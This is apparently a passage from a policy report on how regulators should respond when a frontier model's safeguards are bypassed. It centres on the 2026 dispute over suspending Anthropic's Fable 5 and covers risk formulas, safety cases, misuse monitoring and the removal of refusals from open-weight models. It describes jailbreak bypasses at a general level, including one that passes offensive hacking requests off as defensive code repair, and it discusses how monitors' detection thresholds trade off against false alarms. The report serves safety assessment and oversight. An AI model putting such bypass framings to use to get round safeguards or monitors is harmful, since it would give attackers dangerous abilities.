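or about 3%. An expert who can already do four of the steps succeeds half the time. A tester who reported that the bypass "works on about half of requests" would be right in both cases, yet the expert is 16 times as likely to get everything they need.

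The 3% figure is also fragile because it assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that each step has only one route. If the method either works on the whole project or fails on all of it, the novice's chance is also 50%. If each step instead has two independent routes, each open half the time, the chance of passing a step rises to 75% and the chance of passing all five to about 24%. Anterola and colleagues note that an attacker developing biological weapons may have several ways of completing a stage, and conclude that a calculation with only one route understates the danger.

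FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that attackers blocked by one model could look for another. Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts this possibility in favor of release, because releasing Google's model is less likely to add much risk if a rival's model has equal abilities and weaker protection. That is reasonable for one model alone, but less so if attackers can combine the two.

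The Frontier Model Forum found that AI companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill, and that companies generally set none for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. It suggests that such groups may gain less immediate value from AI, but acknowledges that they could do the greatest harm. The five-step example shows how an expert could gain more than a novice from a narrow bypass if it unblocks the right step. Officials assessing a narrow bypass should therefore ask who is currently stuck at the step it unblocks.

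### How a safety case produces a risk estimate

A developer can explain its reasoning about residual risk in a safety case, which a British defense standard defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a case that the model lacks a dangerous ability from a case that safeguards keep people from using that ability. Fable 5 needs the second kind, at least for hacking, because Anthropic agrees that the underlying model is dangerous.

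*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a detailed example for a fictional AI assistant. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm. The argument depends on how much extra time this person would need because of the safeguards.

Experts first write a set of requests that such a project would require. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer plots the number of requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the hours they spend evading safeguards. Repeated bans would leave red-teamers little time to look for bypasses, so the developer just tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

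The developer then converts time into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards lower *R* by increasing the time needed to reach any given chance of success.

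In a hypothetical example, a project requires 100 answers, which an attacker could collect in 20 days from an assistant with no safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 80. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who collect every answer by 90%, even though they don't permanently block anyone.

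This is a useful way to think about safeguards that specialists can always break eventually. It also gives the developer a reason to keep testing after release, since a bypass posted online could remove most of those 60 days at once. Clymer and colleagues would have red-teamers keep looking for bypasses, including on social media and black markets. They would require the developer to correct the problem within a month of learning that the risk was on course to exceed its limit, by restricting access if better safeguards weren't ready.

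To check whether a one-month repair deadline is fast enough, researchers simulated a universal bypass that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In the simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their projects. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which would have met the deadline.

Both periods are only illustrations. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, and the three months depend on their example settings. The simulation assumes that a bypass doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, though a widely publicized bypass might well increase the number. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits slow projects and leaves quick harms as an open problem. GAO's testers had their attack plans in less than 12 hours, so a one-month response would probably come too late to stop that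 kind of help. The example also assumes that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices, so it doesn't cover an expert who is missing one step.

### What monitoring contributes

Monitoring is hard to evaluate because misuse is rare in real traffic. In an invented example, a million sessions include ten attacks, and a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of innocent sessions. It catches nine attacks but also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so human reviewers must go through more than 100 innocent sessions for each attack they find. If they can't keep up, the developer has to make the monitor less sensitive or accept delays, and either gives attackers a better chance.

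*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes this as a threshold that developers can adjust to suit their capacity for human review. The paper acknowledges that its results probably overstate real safety, because nobody can list every harmful use in advance and real attackers can devise attacks that a test doesn't include. A developer that caught 90% of attacks in a test should therefore assume a lower figure in a safety case, particularly if the reviewers in the test had few false alarms.

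### A 2026 estimate for hacking

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied an expected-harm calculation to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the April version of Mythos. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, divided it among types of attack and attacker, and estimated how much AI would increase each. Their central estimate was that public access to such a model would add about $68 billion a year. To keep the addition under $1 billion, a figure they borrowed from California's AI safety law, safeguards and access limits would have to cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access.

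A regulator should not treat the $68 billion as a forecast. Anterola and colleagues chose all the inputs except the global cost of cybercrime themselves, and they describe their choices as illustrative. They also set the benefit to defenders at zero. The $1 billion in the law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas their estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Their estimate for public access stays above $1 billion even if global cybercrime costs only $100 billion, but how much AI helps criminals remains uncertain.

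The calculation is more useful for showing what a regulator would have to measure. To support a claim that safeguards cut exposure to 1.5%, a developer would need to know how often false identities pass its checks, how often attackers get past its monitoring and how often they take over a legitimate user's account. Much of this evidence may not be public.

Anterola and colleagues produced no comparable figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of their number, success rate or harm against past attacks. Experts can still estimate the chance of completing each stage, but nobody can check those estimates this way either.

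### Testing with and without safeguards

A model can score badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because it refuses to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts.

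Testing models only without safeguards leaves the opposite gap. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared two long-outdated OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both scored 70% to 75% on a test of chemistry knowledge that could be misused. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and tried to get past the safeguards, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models about equally dangerous.

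In the invented example at the start of this section, setting both the chance of a bypass and the chance of avoiding detection to 100% raises the estimated risk from $6 million to $200 million a year. A regulator can't tell from the lower figure alone how much depends on the safeguards continuing to work, or from the higher figure alone whether they work at all.

Outsiders usually can't run the test on a model without safeguards, because only the developer has that version. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving government institutes access to it under strict security. In June, Mythos 5 was already close to a version without safeguards where hacking was concerned. Comparing its results on hard tasks with those of Fable 5 under Amazon's method would have shown officials how much of the model's ability the bypass made available.

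### OpenAI's worst case for an open model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer can't monitor or withdraw those copies or ban their users, and a capable user can train the model to stop refusing requests. For such a user, the formula's chances of a bypass and of avoiding detection are both close to 100%, so the main thing the developer can assess before release is the model's abilities.

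Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

The biology training helped considerably, mostly by removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. The hacking version also scored below o3, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. The biology version was usually the most capable of the open models of the time, but often by a small margin.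 OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and the study contributed to its decision to go ahead.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably understated what attackers could do with those models. However, they used fairly simple tools and a limited set of training examples, so a determined group might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

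They also recognized a weakness in asking only how much each release adds. If ten open models in a row each improve on the last by 5%, no single release looks important, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model that preceded the series. Developers therefore need to consider the total risk as well as the latest increase. The reassuring result applies to one model from 2025, and extending it to stronger open models that nobody has tested this way would be a mistake.

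### From answers on a screen to results in a laboratory

The added chance of success is the hardest term to measure, because a model can give a correct answer that the user still can't put into practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A risk estimate that used this more than threefold increase directly could overstate how much AI raises a novice's chance of success in practice.

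*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on tasks modeled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each person was in.

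Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People with AI often got further before failing, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. But the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

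The result is also a reason for caution about expert estimates. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the trial detected no increase from AI. Clymer and colleagues' method relies on experts to estimate much the same quantity.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, though, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the range was 0.69 to 2.35. Applying that second range to the internet group's 6.6% gives anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 9, which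 is a very wide range to put into a risk formula.

The participants had an easier job than a real attacker in some respects. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and an attacker more skilled with AI might have gotten more help from it.

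The trial's most serious limitation for a decision made now is probably the age of its models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. Anterola and colleagues report that scores on a test of practical virology knowledge rose from about 35% for Opus 4 to about 52% for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. The trial shows that such scores don't translate directly into laboratory success, but the increase makes it unsafe to assume that the effect is still as small as the trial found. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

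Test results should also be closer to real-world results for hacking than for laboratory work, because the attack takes place on computers. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while none of the earlier models they list had completed it. Success in a simulation doesn't establish the success rate against a company's live network. But a regulator who was reassured by the laboratory trial about Fable 5's cyber safeguards would be relying on physical obstacles that hackers don't face.

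## Whether the possibility of a complete bypass should decide

Nobody had demonstrated a complete bypass of Fable 5 when the government acted on June 12. Officials feared that one would soon follow, and much of the dispute was about how far that fear could justify taking a product off the market.

### The positions in June

David Sacks made the best-known case for acting on any bypass. His post started from the premise that Fable 5 is Mythos with safeguards added, and Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that premise when he reproduced the post and answered it point by point in the newsletter thezvi. Sacks argued that if the safeguards fail, people who should not have Mythos's hacking abilities will get them. He concluded that Anthropic had to fix any flaw, "big or small", and could hardly call a way into a "cyber weapon" not serious. In the talks that followed, officials reportedly wanted safeguards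 that nobody could get around.

Sacks seems to have meant something between a duty to repair every flaw and a rule that every flaw justifies a suspension, since he blamed the order on Anthropic's refusal to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. If a flaw takes weeks to repair, the result is much the same as under an any-bypass standard. Other officials may have wanted less. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", but developers can't design safeguards to meet that standard.

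Anthropic replied on June 12 that a narrow bypass should not cause the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers. Anthropic also stressed that no tester had found a universal bypass. It did not say that only a universal bypass could justify action, although this emphasis may suggest such a standard, and it later drafted a graded severity scale. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

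CNAS argued for a graded standard, reasoning that bypasses will keep appearing and that officials should care how much risk each one creates. Many security professionals took a similar view. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed the June open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. They asked the government to lift the controls and re-examine its analysis, which makes sense only if the severity of a bypass matters.

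Hardly anyone argued openly for an unprotected-capability standard, but one official came close. The official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, which would check that the government's national security systems were hardened enough. Such a rule depends on what the model can do, so a reported bypass would make little difference.

### Whether perfect safeguards are possible

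CNAS explains that developers cannot promise that nobody will get past their safeguards. A safeguard learns from examples which requests to block, and no set of examples can cover every possible request. If a chatbot reads text as word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of just 20 fragments, and a developer can test only a tiny share of them. CNAS concludes that every model is vulnerable in principle, although developers can make attacks much harder in practice.

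This falls short of a proof. A filter that blocks every message is impossible to bypass, so the claim must be that nobody can make a model both useful and perfectly resistant. Mowshowitz makes that claim when he writes that a fully safe model would be fully useless. Anthropic "suspects" that perfect resistance is not currently possible for any developer, and on June 30 it called full robustness "probably impossible". The best evidence for the claim is the record of past tests, including UK AISI's success against every model it had tested by December 2025.

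Anthropic argued against the suspension on the grounds that perfect safeguards are impossible, but a regulator could accept that premise and conclude that models this dangerous should stay off the market. Governments ban other products that nobody can make safe. The argument does show that demanding unbreakable safeguards amounts to a ban. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release as soon as possible, and officials who want that cannot consistently demand unbreakable safeguards.

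Simple arithmetic helps test Anthropic's prediction that the standard would halt new releases. The controls lasted 18 days, and 0DIN counted at least 11 working bypasses of Fable 5. If each had led to a suspension of the same length, 11 consecutive suspensions would have made Fable 5 unavailable for 198 days. The 91 bypasses it counted for Opus 4.8 would have kept that model offline for about four and a half years. One repair may close several bypasses, so the real figures would be lower, but even then a developer could not plan a business around them.

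Anthropic's prediction was too broad in one respect, because officials were applying their standard only to models at Mythos's level, which in June meant only one developer. But Anthropic had written at launch that more capable models would arrive within months, so the standard might soon have applied to its competitors too.

Mowshowitz thought the outcome depended on what the government was asking for. Anthropic could probably block one particular bypass within days, even if the repair was crude and the bypass harmless. He was willing to accept a Fable 5 that answered only 90% of sessions by itself, instead of 95%, since the alternative was no Fable 5 at all. But Anthropic could not guarantee that nobody would find another bypass of the same kind.

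### Releasing a model whose safeguards will probably fail

The best argument for an unprotected-capability standard comes from Anthropic's own statements. In its launch post, the company wrote that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards, and that completely preventing universal bypasses is probably impossible. Three days later it wrote that someone would probably find one eventually. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5 expecting that somebody would eventually have access to something close to Mythos 5. Vidoc Security points out that a bypass only removes the restriction on an ability the model already had.

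Anthropic answers that it can make universal bypasses so slow and expensive to find that it will detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Suppose outsiders find two universal bypasses a year and the developer closes each one after five days. The model's dangerous abilities are then available for ten days a year, less than 3% of the time, and only to people who know the method. Without safeguards, everyone would have access to them all year. On these assumptions, a developer that expects universal bypasses can still have a good case for releasing the model.

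The case for release is weaker if the developer doesn't know about the bypass. A criminal group or intelligence service that kept its method secret for six months would have the model's full abilities for that time, and such groups are probably among the people best able to do damage with them. Anthropic's phrase "at scale" also doesn't cover a single successful attack, which could be a disaster if the target were a power grid. The argument for release therefore works better for ordinary cybercrime, where the harm builds up over many attacks, than for dangers where one success would be intolerable. It hardly works for models with published weights, since the developer can't repair copies that other people already have.

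Applied as a general rule, though, an unprotected-capability standard would give developers little reason to improve their safeguards, because better safeguards would never change the regulator's decision. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but under this standard their work would not have affected the decision. The public would also lose a model that it uses mainly for tasks the safeguards don't block, since more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered the classifiers.

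The standard has the advantage of forcing a decision before release, when no customers depend on the model and officials have more than an afternoon to decide. Anthropic published its expectations about universal bypasses on June 9. Anyone who found them unacceptable could have objected that day, and would have learned little from Amazon's report two days later. By the same reasoning, accepting the release on those terms also meant accepting that people would find narrow bypasses.

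Anthropic's prediction supports tolerating narrow bypasses only if one already agrees that the release was justified. The prediction can't establish that by itself, because whether the release was justified depends on how quickly the developer notices a universal bypass and how much harm an attacker can do before then.

### Whether a narrow bypass reveals a deeper weakness

Sacks's argument works only if the failure of one safeguard in one case means that the others are likely to fail too. Anthropic disagreed because of its safety margin, and it had some evidence that the core dangerous requests stayed blocked. It reported in its launch post that an outside partner had used 30 publicly known bypass techniques to ask Fable 5 for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defenses, and that the model complied with none of the requests.

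Writing for Luta Security, Katie Moussouris defended Fable 5 with an argument that helps Sacks's case. She argued that the method worked because the requests were defensive, and that Anthropic could not remove the behavior without making the model worse at repairing software. If she is right, the weakness comes from the task itself, because attackers and defenders both begin by finding the flaw. A new classifier might never fully separate the two, and the same weakness could affect requests to find much harder flaws.

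A weakness that basic is also grounds for a higher score on Anthropic's draft severity scale. So Moussouris's best reason for calling the export controls pointless was also a reason to take the bypass more seriously than its results suggested.

Each side was partly right. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique, so the problem could be fixed. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. It is harder to tell whether the classifier fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the version that Amazon found.

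### Whether a repair would come too late

Some harm can't be undone. If an attacker uses Fable 5 to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software, the attacker will still know about them after the model is withdrawn. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to bypass safeguards and that Russian cybercriminals have used bypasses, so a regulator can't assume that only researchers are looking for bypasses.

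A serious problem with a complete-bypass standard is that an attacker may have a universal bypass before anyone demonstrates one to the regulator. Attackers also may not need one, since they can use a different narrow bypass for each target and find another when the developer blocks one.

Supporters of early action can add that a suspension is temporary. Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks, whereas a major cyberattack might do damage that lasts for years. But a suspension can also have permanent effects. During those weeks, criminals might find a flaw in a hospital's systems that its security team would have used the model to find first, and restoring access afterwards wouldn't help the hospital.

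How fast the harm happens also matters. A developer has many chances to notice a long hacking operation, and a suspension that begins on the second day could stop most of it. The government acted about a day after hearing about the Fable 5 bypass. That is fast for a regulator, but it would have been too slow to stop someone who wanted only an attack plan like the ones GAO's investigators obtained. The danger of irreversible harm is therefore often a better argument for testing a model thoroughly before release than for recalling it quickly afterwards.

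### Whether similar models excuse the risk

Anthropic argued that the bypass added nothing because GPT-5.5 and other models could produce the same results. Mowshowitz reasoned that if those results were dangerous enough to require a suspension, GPT-5.5 was dangerous too, yet the government had not asked OpenAI to fix or withdraw it.

The comparison is a good argument against suspending Fable 5 alone, since attackers could have used another model while everyone else lost access to this one. But it doesn't show that the shared ability is harmless, since every developer could offer the same excuse. A regulator who thinks the help is too dangerous has to act on all the models that provide it, perhaps by giving every developer the same deadline to fix the problem.

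Officials could answer that only Anthropic's model had Mythos-level abilities for a bypass to expose. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the results in Amazon's report were not the main problem. It is also unclear how consistently anyone was applying a standard, since testers found universal bypasses of GPT-5.5 in April and of GPT-5.6 Sol later, yet OpenAI continued to sell both models. Unless OpenAI had already repaired the April bypass, a complete-bypass standard would have given the government a stronger case in June against GPT-5.5 than against Fable 5.

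The advantage that officials wanted to protect may also be short-lived. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't restrict, to match Fable and Mythos within months. Vidoc Security reports that it reproduced "important parts" of Anthropic's published Mythos findings using public models and an open-source agent, though it's unclear how much of the harder work it could match. If attackers will soon have equally good tools from elsewhere, a suspension delays them only briefly. The delay could still help if defenders used it to repair their software, but they would want the best available models for that work.

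### What defenders lose in a suspension

Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Amazon's concerns centered on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, according to several people familiar with them. A proof of concept is code that shows a flaw is real, and security teams often use one to understand and fix the flaw. Axios reports that experts feared developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders already rely on, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

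Moussouris had seen a similar problem with an earlier export control. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added rules on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rules and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. The episode shows the risk of restricting a technique without considering who uses it and why. It also suggests that mistakes in export controls can take much longer to correct than the Fable 5 order did.

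Losing Fable 5 did less immediate harm to defenders than it might seem, because its classifiers already routed much security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Security teams probably lost far more when Mythos 5 went offline, and the government could have avoided much of that damage by restricting only Fable 5.

Most of the remaining loss fell on people whose work had little to do with security. In Anthropic's launch post, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic chose that example to promote the model, but even much smaller time savings add up when a product has so many users.

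Some of the harm also continued after the suspension ended. In a later article, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders, and pointed out that software flaws remain even when a model has more trouble finding them. An any-bypass standard would probably make this worse, because developers would respond to each reported bypass by blocking more harmless related work.

### Whether recalls discourage reporting

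The government learned about the bypass because Amazon chose to mention it. If any such report can take a product off the market, a company that depends on a model, or has invested in its developer, has good reason to stay quiet. A competitor has reason to report a bypass, since doing so might remove a rival's best product. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House.

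An any-bypass standard would also give developers less reason to look for weaknesses or admit to them. Anthropic published UK AISI's progress toward a universal bypass on the day it launched Fable 5. Under this standard, that disclosure would have been enough to restrict the model, so a cautious developer might give its next testers less time or publish less of what they found. AI Frontiers describes a similar problem with lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone prove negligence.

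Outside experts might also reasonably hesitate to give a second opinion on the next bypass. Axios reports that the administration portrayed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" after Anthropic brought her in to assess Amazon's concerns.

But too little pressure from regulators can be just as bad for reporting. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, reported a universal bypass to SpaceXAI in October 2025. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. The article also credits outside pressure after the suspension for Anthropic's program for reporting cyber bypasses, which is much more permissive than its program for biological and chemical weapons.

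The threat of a suspension can therefore improve reporting or damage it, depending on what triggers the suspension. If the existence of a bypass is enough, a developer is better off not knowing about one. A developer benefits from finding and fixing a serious bypass early if the regulator acts only when such bypasses are ignored. The administration's account of what happened in June is closer to the second rule, because officials said they would have held back if Anthropic had cooperated. But developers can respond to such a rule only if they know about it beforehand, and Anthropic's source said the company had 90 minutes.

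### A threshold for suspension

Many of these disagreements come down to two quantities that a regulator can compare. Let *C* be the cost of suspending a model for a certain period, including what ordinary users and defenders lose. Let *H* be the harm that the suspension would prevent if attackers obtained a complete bypass during that period, and let *p* be the chance that they do. Leaving the model on sale has an expected cost of *pH*, so a suspension is worthwhile when

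*p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose that suspending a model would cost $200 million and would prevent $20 billion of harm if attackers obtained a complete bypass. Both figures are invented. The regulator should then suspend the model if the chance of a complete bypass during the suspension period exceeds 1%.

*H* should include only harm that the suspension would prevent. If attackers could do half of the $20 billion in damage with other models, *H* is $10 billion and the threshold rises to 2%. If the developer's monitoring would also stop half of the remaining damage, the threshold rises to 4%. A bypass that only a government laboratory has found counts toward *p* only to the extent that attackers might find it too.

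The next table shows how people can agree about the chance of a complete bypass and still disagree about a suspension. The figures are again invented because nobody in the June dispute published any, but the reasons come from arguments people made. In every row, the chance of a complete bypass is 5%.

| View of the suspension | Cost | Harm prevented | Threshold | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
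| The model is a cyber weapon and the developer can fix it in days | $100 million | $50 billion | 0.2% | Suspend |
| Example above | $200 million | $20 billion | 1% | Suspend |
| Customers lose a great deal and monitoring would stop most attacks | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | Leave on sale |
| Defenders need the model and attackers have alternatives | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% | Leave on sale |

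The first row is close to Sacks's position, the third to Anthropic's and the last to Moussouris's. All three already agree on the probability, so better red-teaming would not resolve their disagreement. They would need better evidence about how much damage an unprotected Mythos-class model could do and how much defenders depend on it.

The four standards also handle *p* differently. An unprotected-capability standard in effect sets it at 100%, while a complete-bypass standard sets it at zero until someone demonstrates a universal bypass. Under an any-bypass standard, the regulator assumes that every bypass pushes *p* over the threshold. Only a graded standard requires anyone to estimate *p* instead of assuming the answer, which is harder.

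Lengthening a suspension does not necessarily strengthen the case for it. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of obtaining a complete bypass over a year, spread evenly. The chance in any 18 days is about 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold that applies if an 18-day suspension costs $200 million. Suspending the model for the whole year would cover the full 10%, but it would cost about $4 billion, which would raise the threshold to 20%. The case for suspension is strongest when the danger is unusually high for a short time, such as when someone has published a bypass method and the developer is still working on a repair.

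Uncertainty about *p* can strengthen the government's case for suspension. On June 12, an official might have thought two possibilities equally likely. Either Anthropic was right and *p* was 0.1%, or Amazon's report was a sign of much worse to come and *p* was 10%. The average is about 5%, well above a threshold of 1%. Even an official who suspected that Anthropic was right could therefore have had a reason to suspend the model until someone ran further tests.

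However, finding one narrow bypass should seldom change the decision. Suppose again that testers find one in 95% of the models that attackers will soon break completely and in 80% of the others. Finding one then raises an estimated 0.84% chance of a complete break only to about 1%. With a 1% threshold for suspension, this changes the decision only for a regulator whose earlier estimate was between those two figures. If testers instead find a method that works on several unrelated tasks, and such methods turn up in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, as before, suspension is justified for any regulator whose earlier estimate was above about 0.17%. A regulator who already thought the chance was over 1% had reason to object before Fable 5 went on sale, whether or not Amazon found anything.

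## Choosing a response, checking the fix and lifting a restriction

A regulator responding to a bypass usually has options short of taking the model off sale. The developer can repair the safeguards while the model stays available, or limit the riskiest tasks to people it has vetted. Governments can request any of these measures, but what they can order depends on the law, and in June 2026 the United States had no law written to authorize such orders.

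### From a patch to a suspension

Suppose the puzzle publisher learns that readers can get crossword solutions by asking its chatbot to proofread a grid full of guesses. The publisher could block that request, or block every question about filled-in grids. It could let only verified crossword editors ask such questions, ban the readers who abused the trick, or take the chatbot offline. It could also stop offering a prize for the solution, so that cheating no longer earns a reward.

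A regulator dealing with a dangerous model has much the same options. The first five in the table run roughly from mildest to strongest. The last one doesn't restrict the model, so it can be used with any of the others. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | Finding that would justify it | How fast it works | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the reported method | The bypass is real but gives attackers little they lack | Days to weeks | Small if the patch is precise |
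| Widen the safety margin | The method still works when testers reword it | Hours for a crude change, weeks for a careful one | The model refuses more harmless requests from everyone |
| Require identity checks for risky tasks | The bypass unblocks work that defenders need and classifiers can't tell from an attack | Days if the developer already vets users, otherwise weeks | Delay and paperwork, and some honest researchers will not qualify |
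| Limit certain users | Particular accounts or groups are misusing the model | Minutes for a known account, much longer for a group the developer can't identify | Innocent members of the group lose access |
| Suspend the model | Attackers could soon do severe harm that no quicker measure would prevent | Hours | Everyone loses access |
| Harden likely targets | Attackers have the ability already, or will soon get it elsewhere | Weeks to years | None for the model's users, but the targets' owners have to do the work |

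The fastest measures are also the crudest, so a regulator may want to use one briefly while the developer builds something more precise. On June 12, for example, officials could have asked Anthropic to send far more programming requests to Opus 4.8 while the company trained a new classifier. Because Amazon's researchers had presented their work as ordinary code repair, Anthropic would have had to redirect many ordinary repair requests too. This would have annoyed programmers but not affected people using Fable 5 to write reports or analyze data.

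Identity checks suit cybersecurity particularly well because so much of the work is dual use. But they do little about a bypass in the public version unless the developer also blocks the task there. Otherwise an attacker can ignore the version for vetted users and keep using the bypass.

Hardening is slow, but it protects against every model, including foreign and open-weight models that American orders cannot restrict. It makes the most sense when a bypass reveals an ability that will soon be common.

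Anthropic has said that in the worst cases it would start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity of a bypass. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of a worst case is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A regulator would want the developer to act well before anyone uses a bypass this way, because a method that could do this much damage is already an emergency.

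### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department had previously used such letters mostly to restrict exports of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal forum. The letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. Unlike a chip exporter, which knows where its shipments are going, Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities.

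Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, apart from permanent residents. A French engineer in Ohio on a work visa would have needed a license, but an American colleague in the same office would not.

Many people also reach a model through other companies' products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns clients that a restricted model may be built into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. Anthropic may then see only the company's account, and the company may not have recorded which employees are foreign nationals. The firm advised customers to trace every system that might call either model and to check that no other provider was still routing requests to the models.

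Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, restricting access on that basis would have been a poor response to a bypass. An American criminal could have kept using Amazon's method, and a Canadian hospital would have lost the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that restricting foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order made more sense as a response to suspected Chinese access to Mythos, where the main concern was the user's connections abroad.

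### Whether using a model counts as an export

It is unclear whether the department had the power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. The department relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

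Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Giving a foreign employee of Anthropic a copy of Fable 5's weights would probably qualify. An ordinary user receives only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

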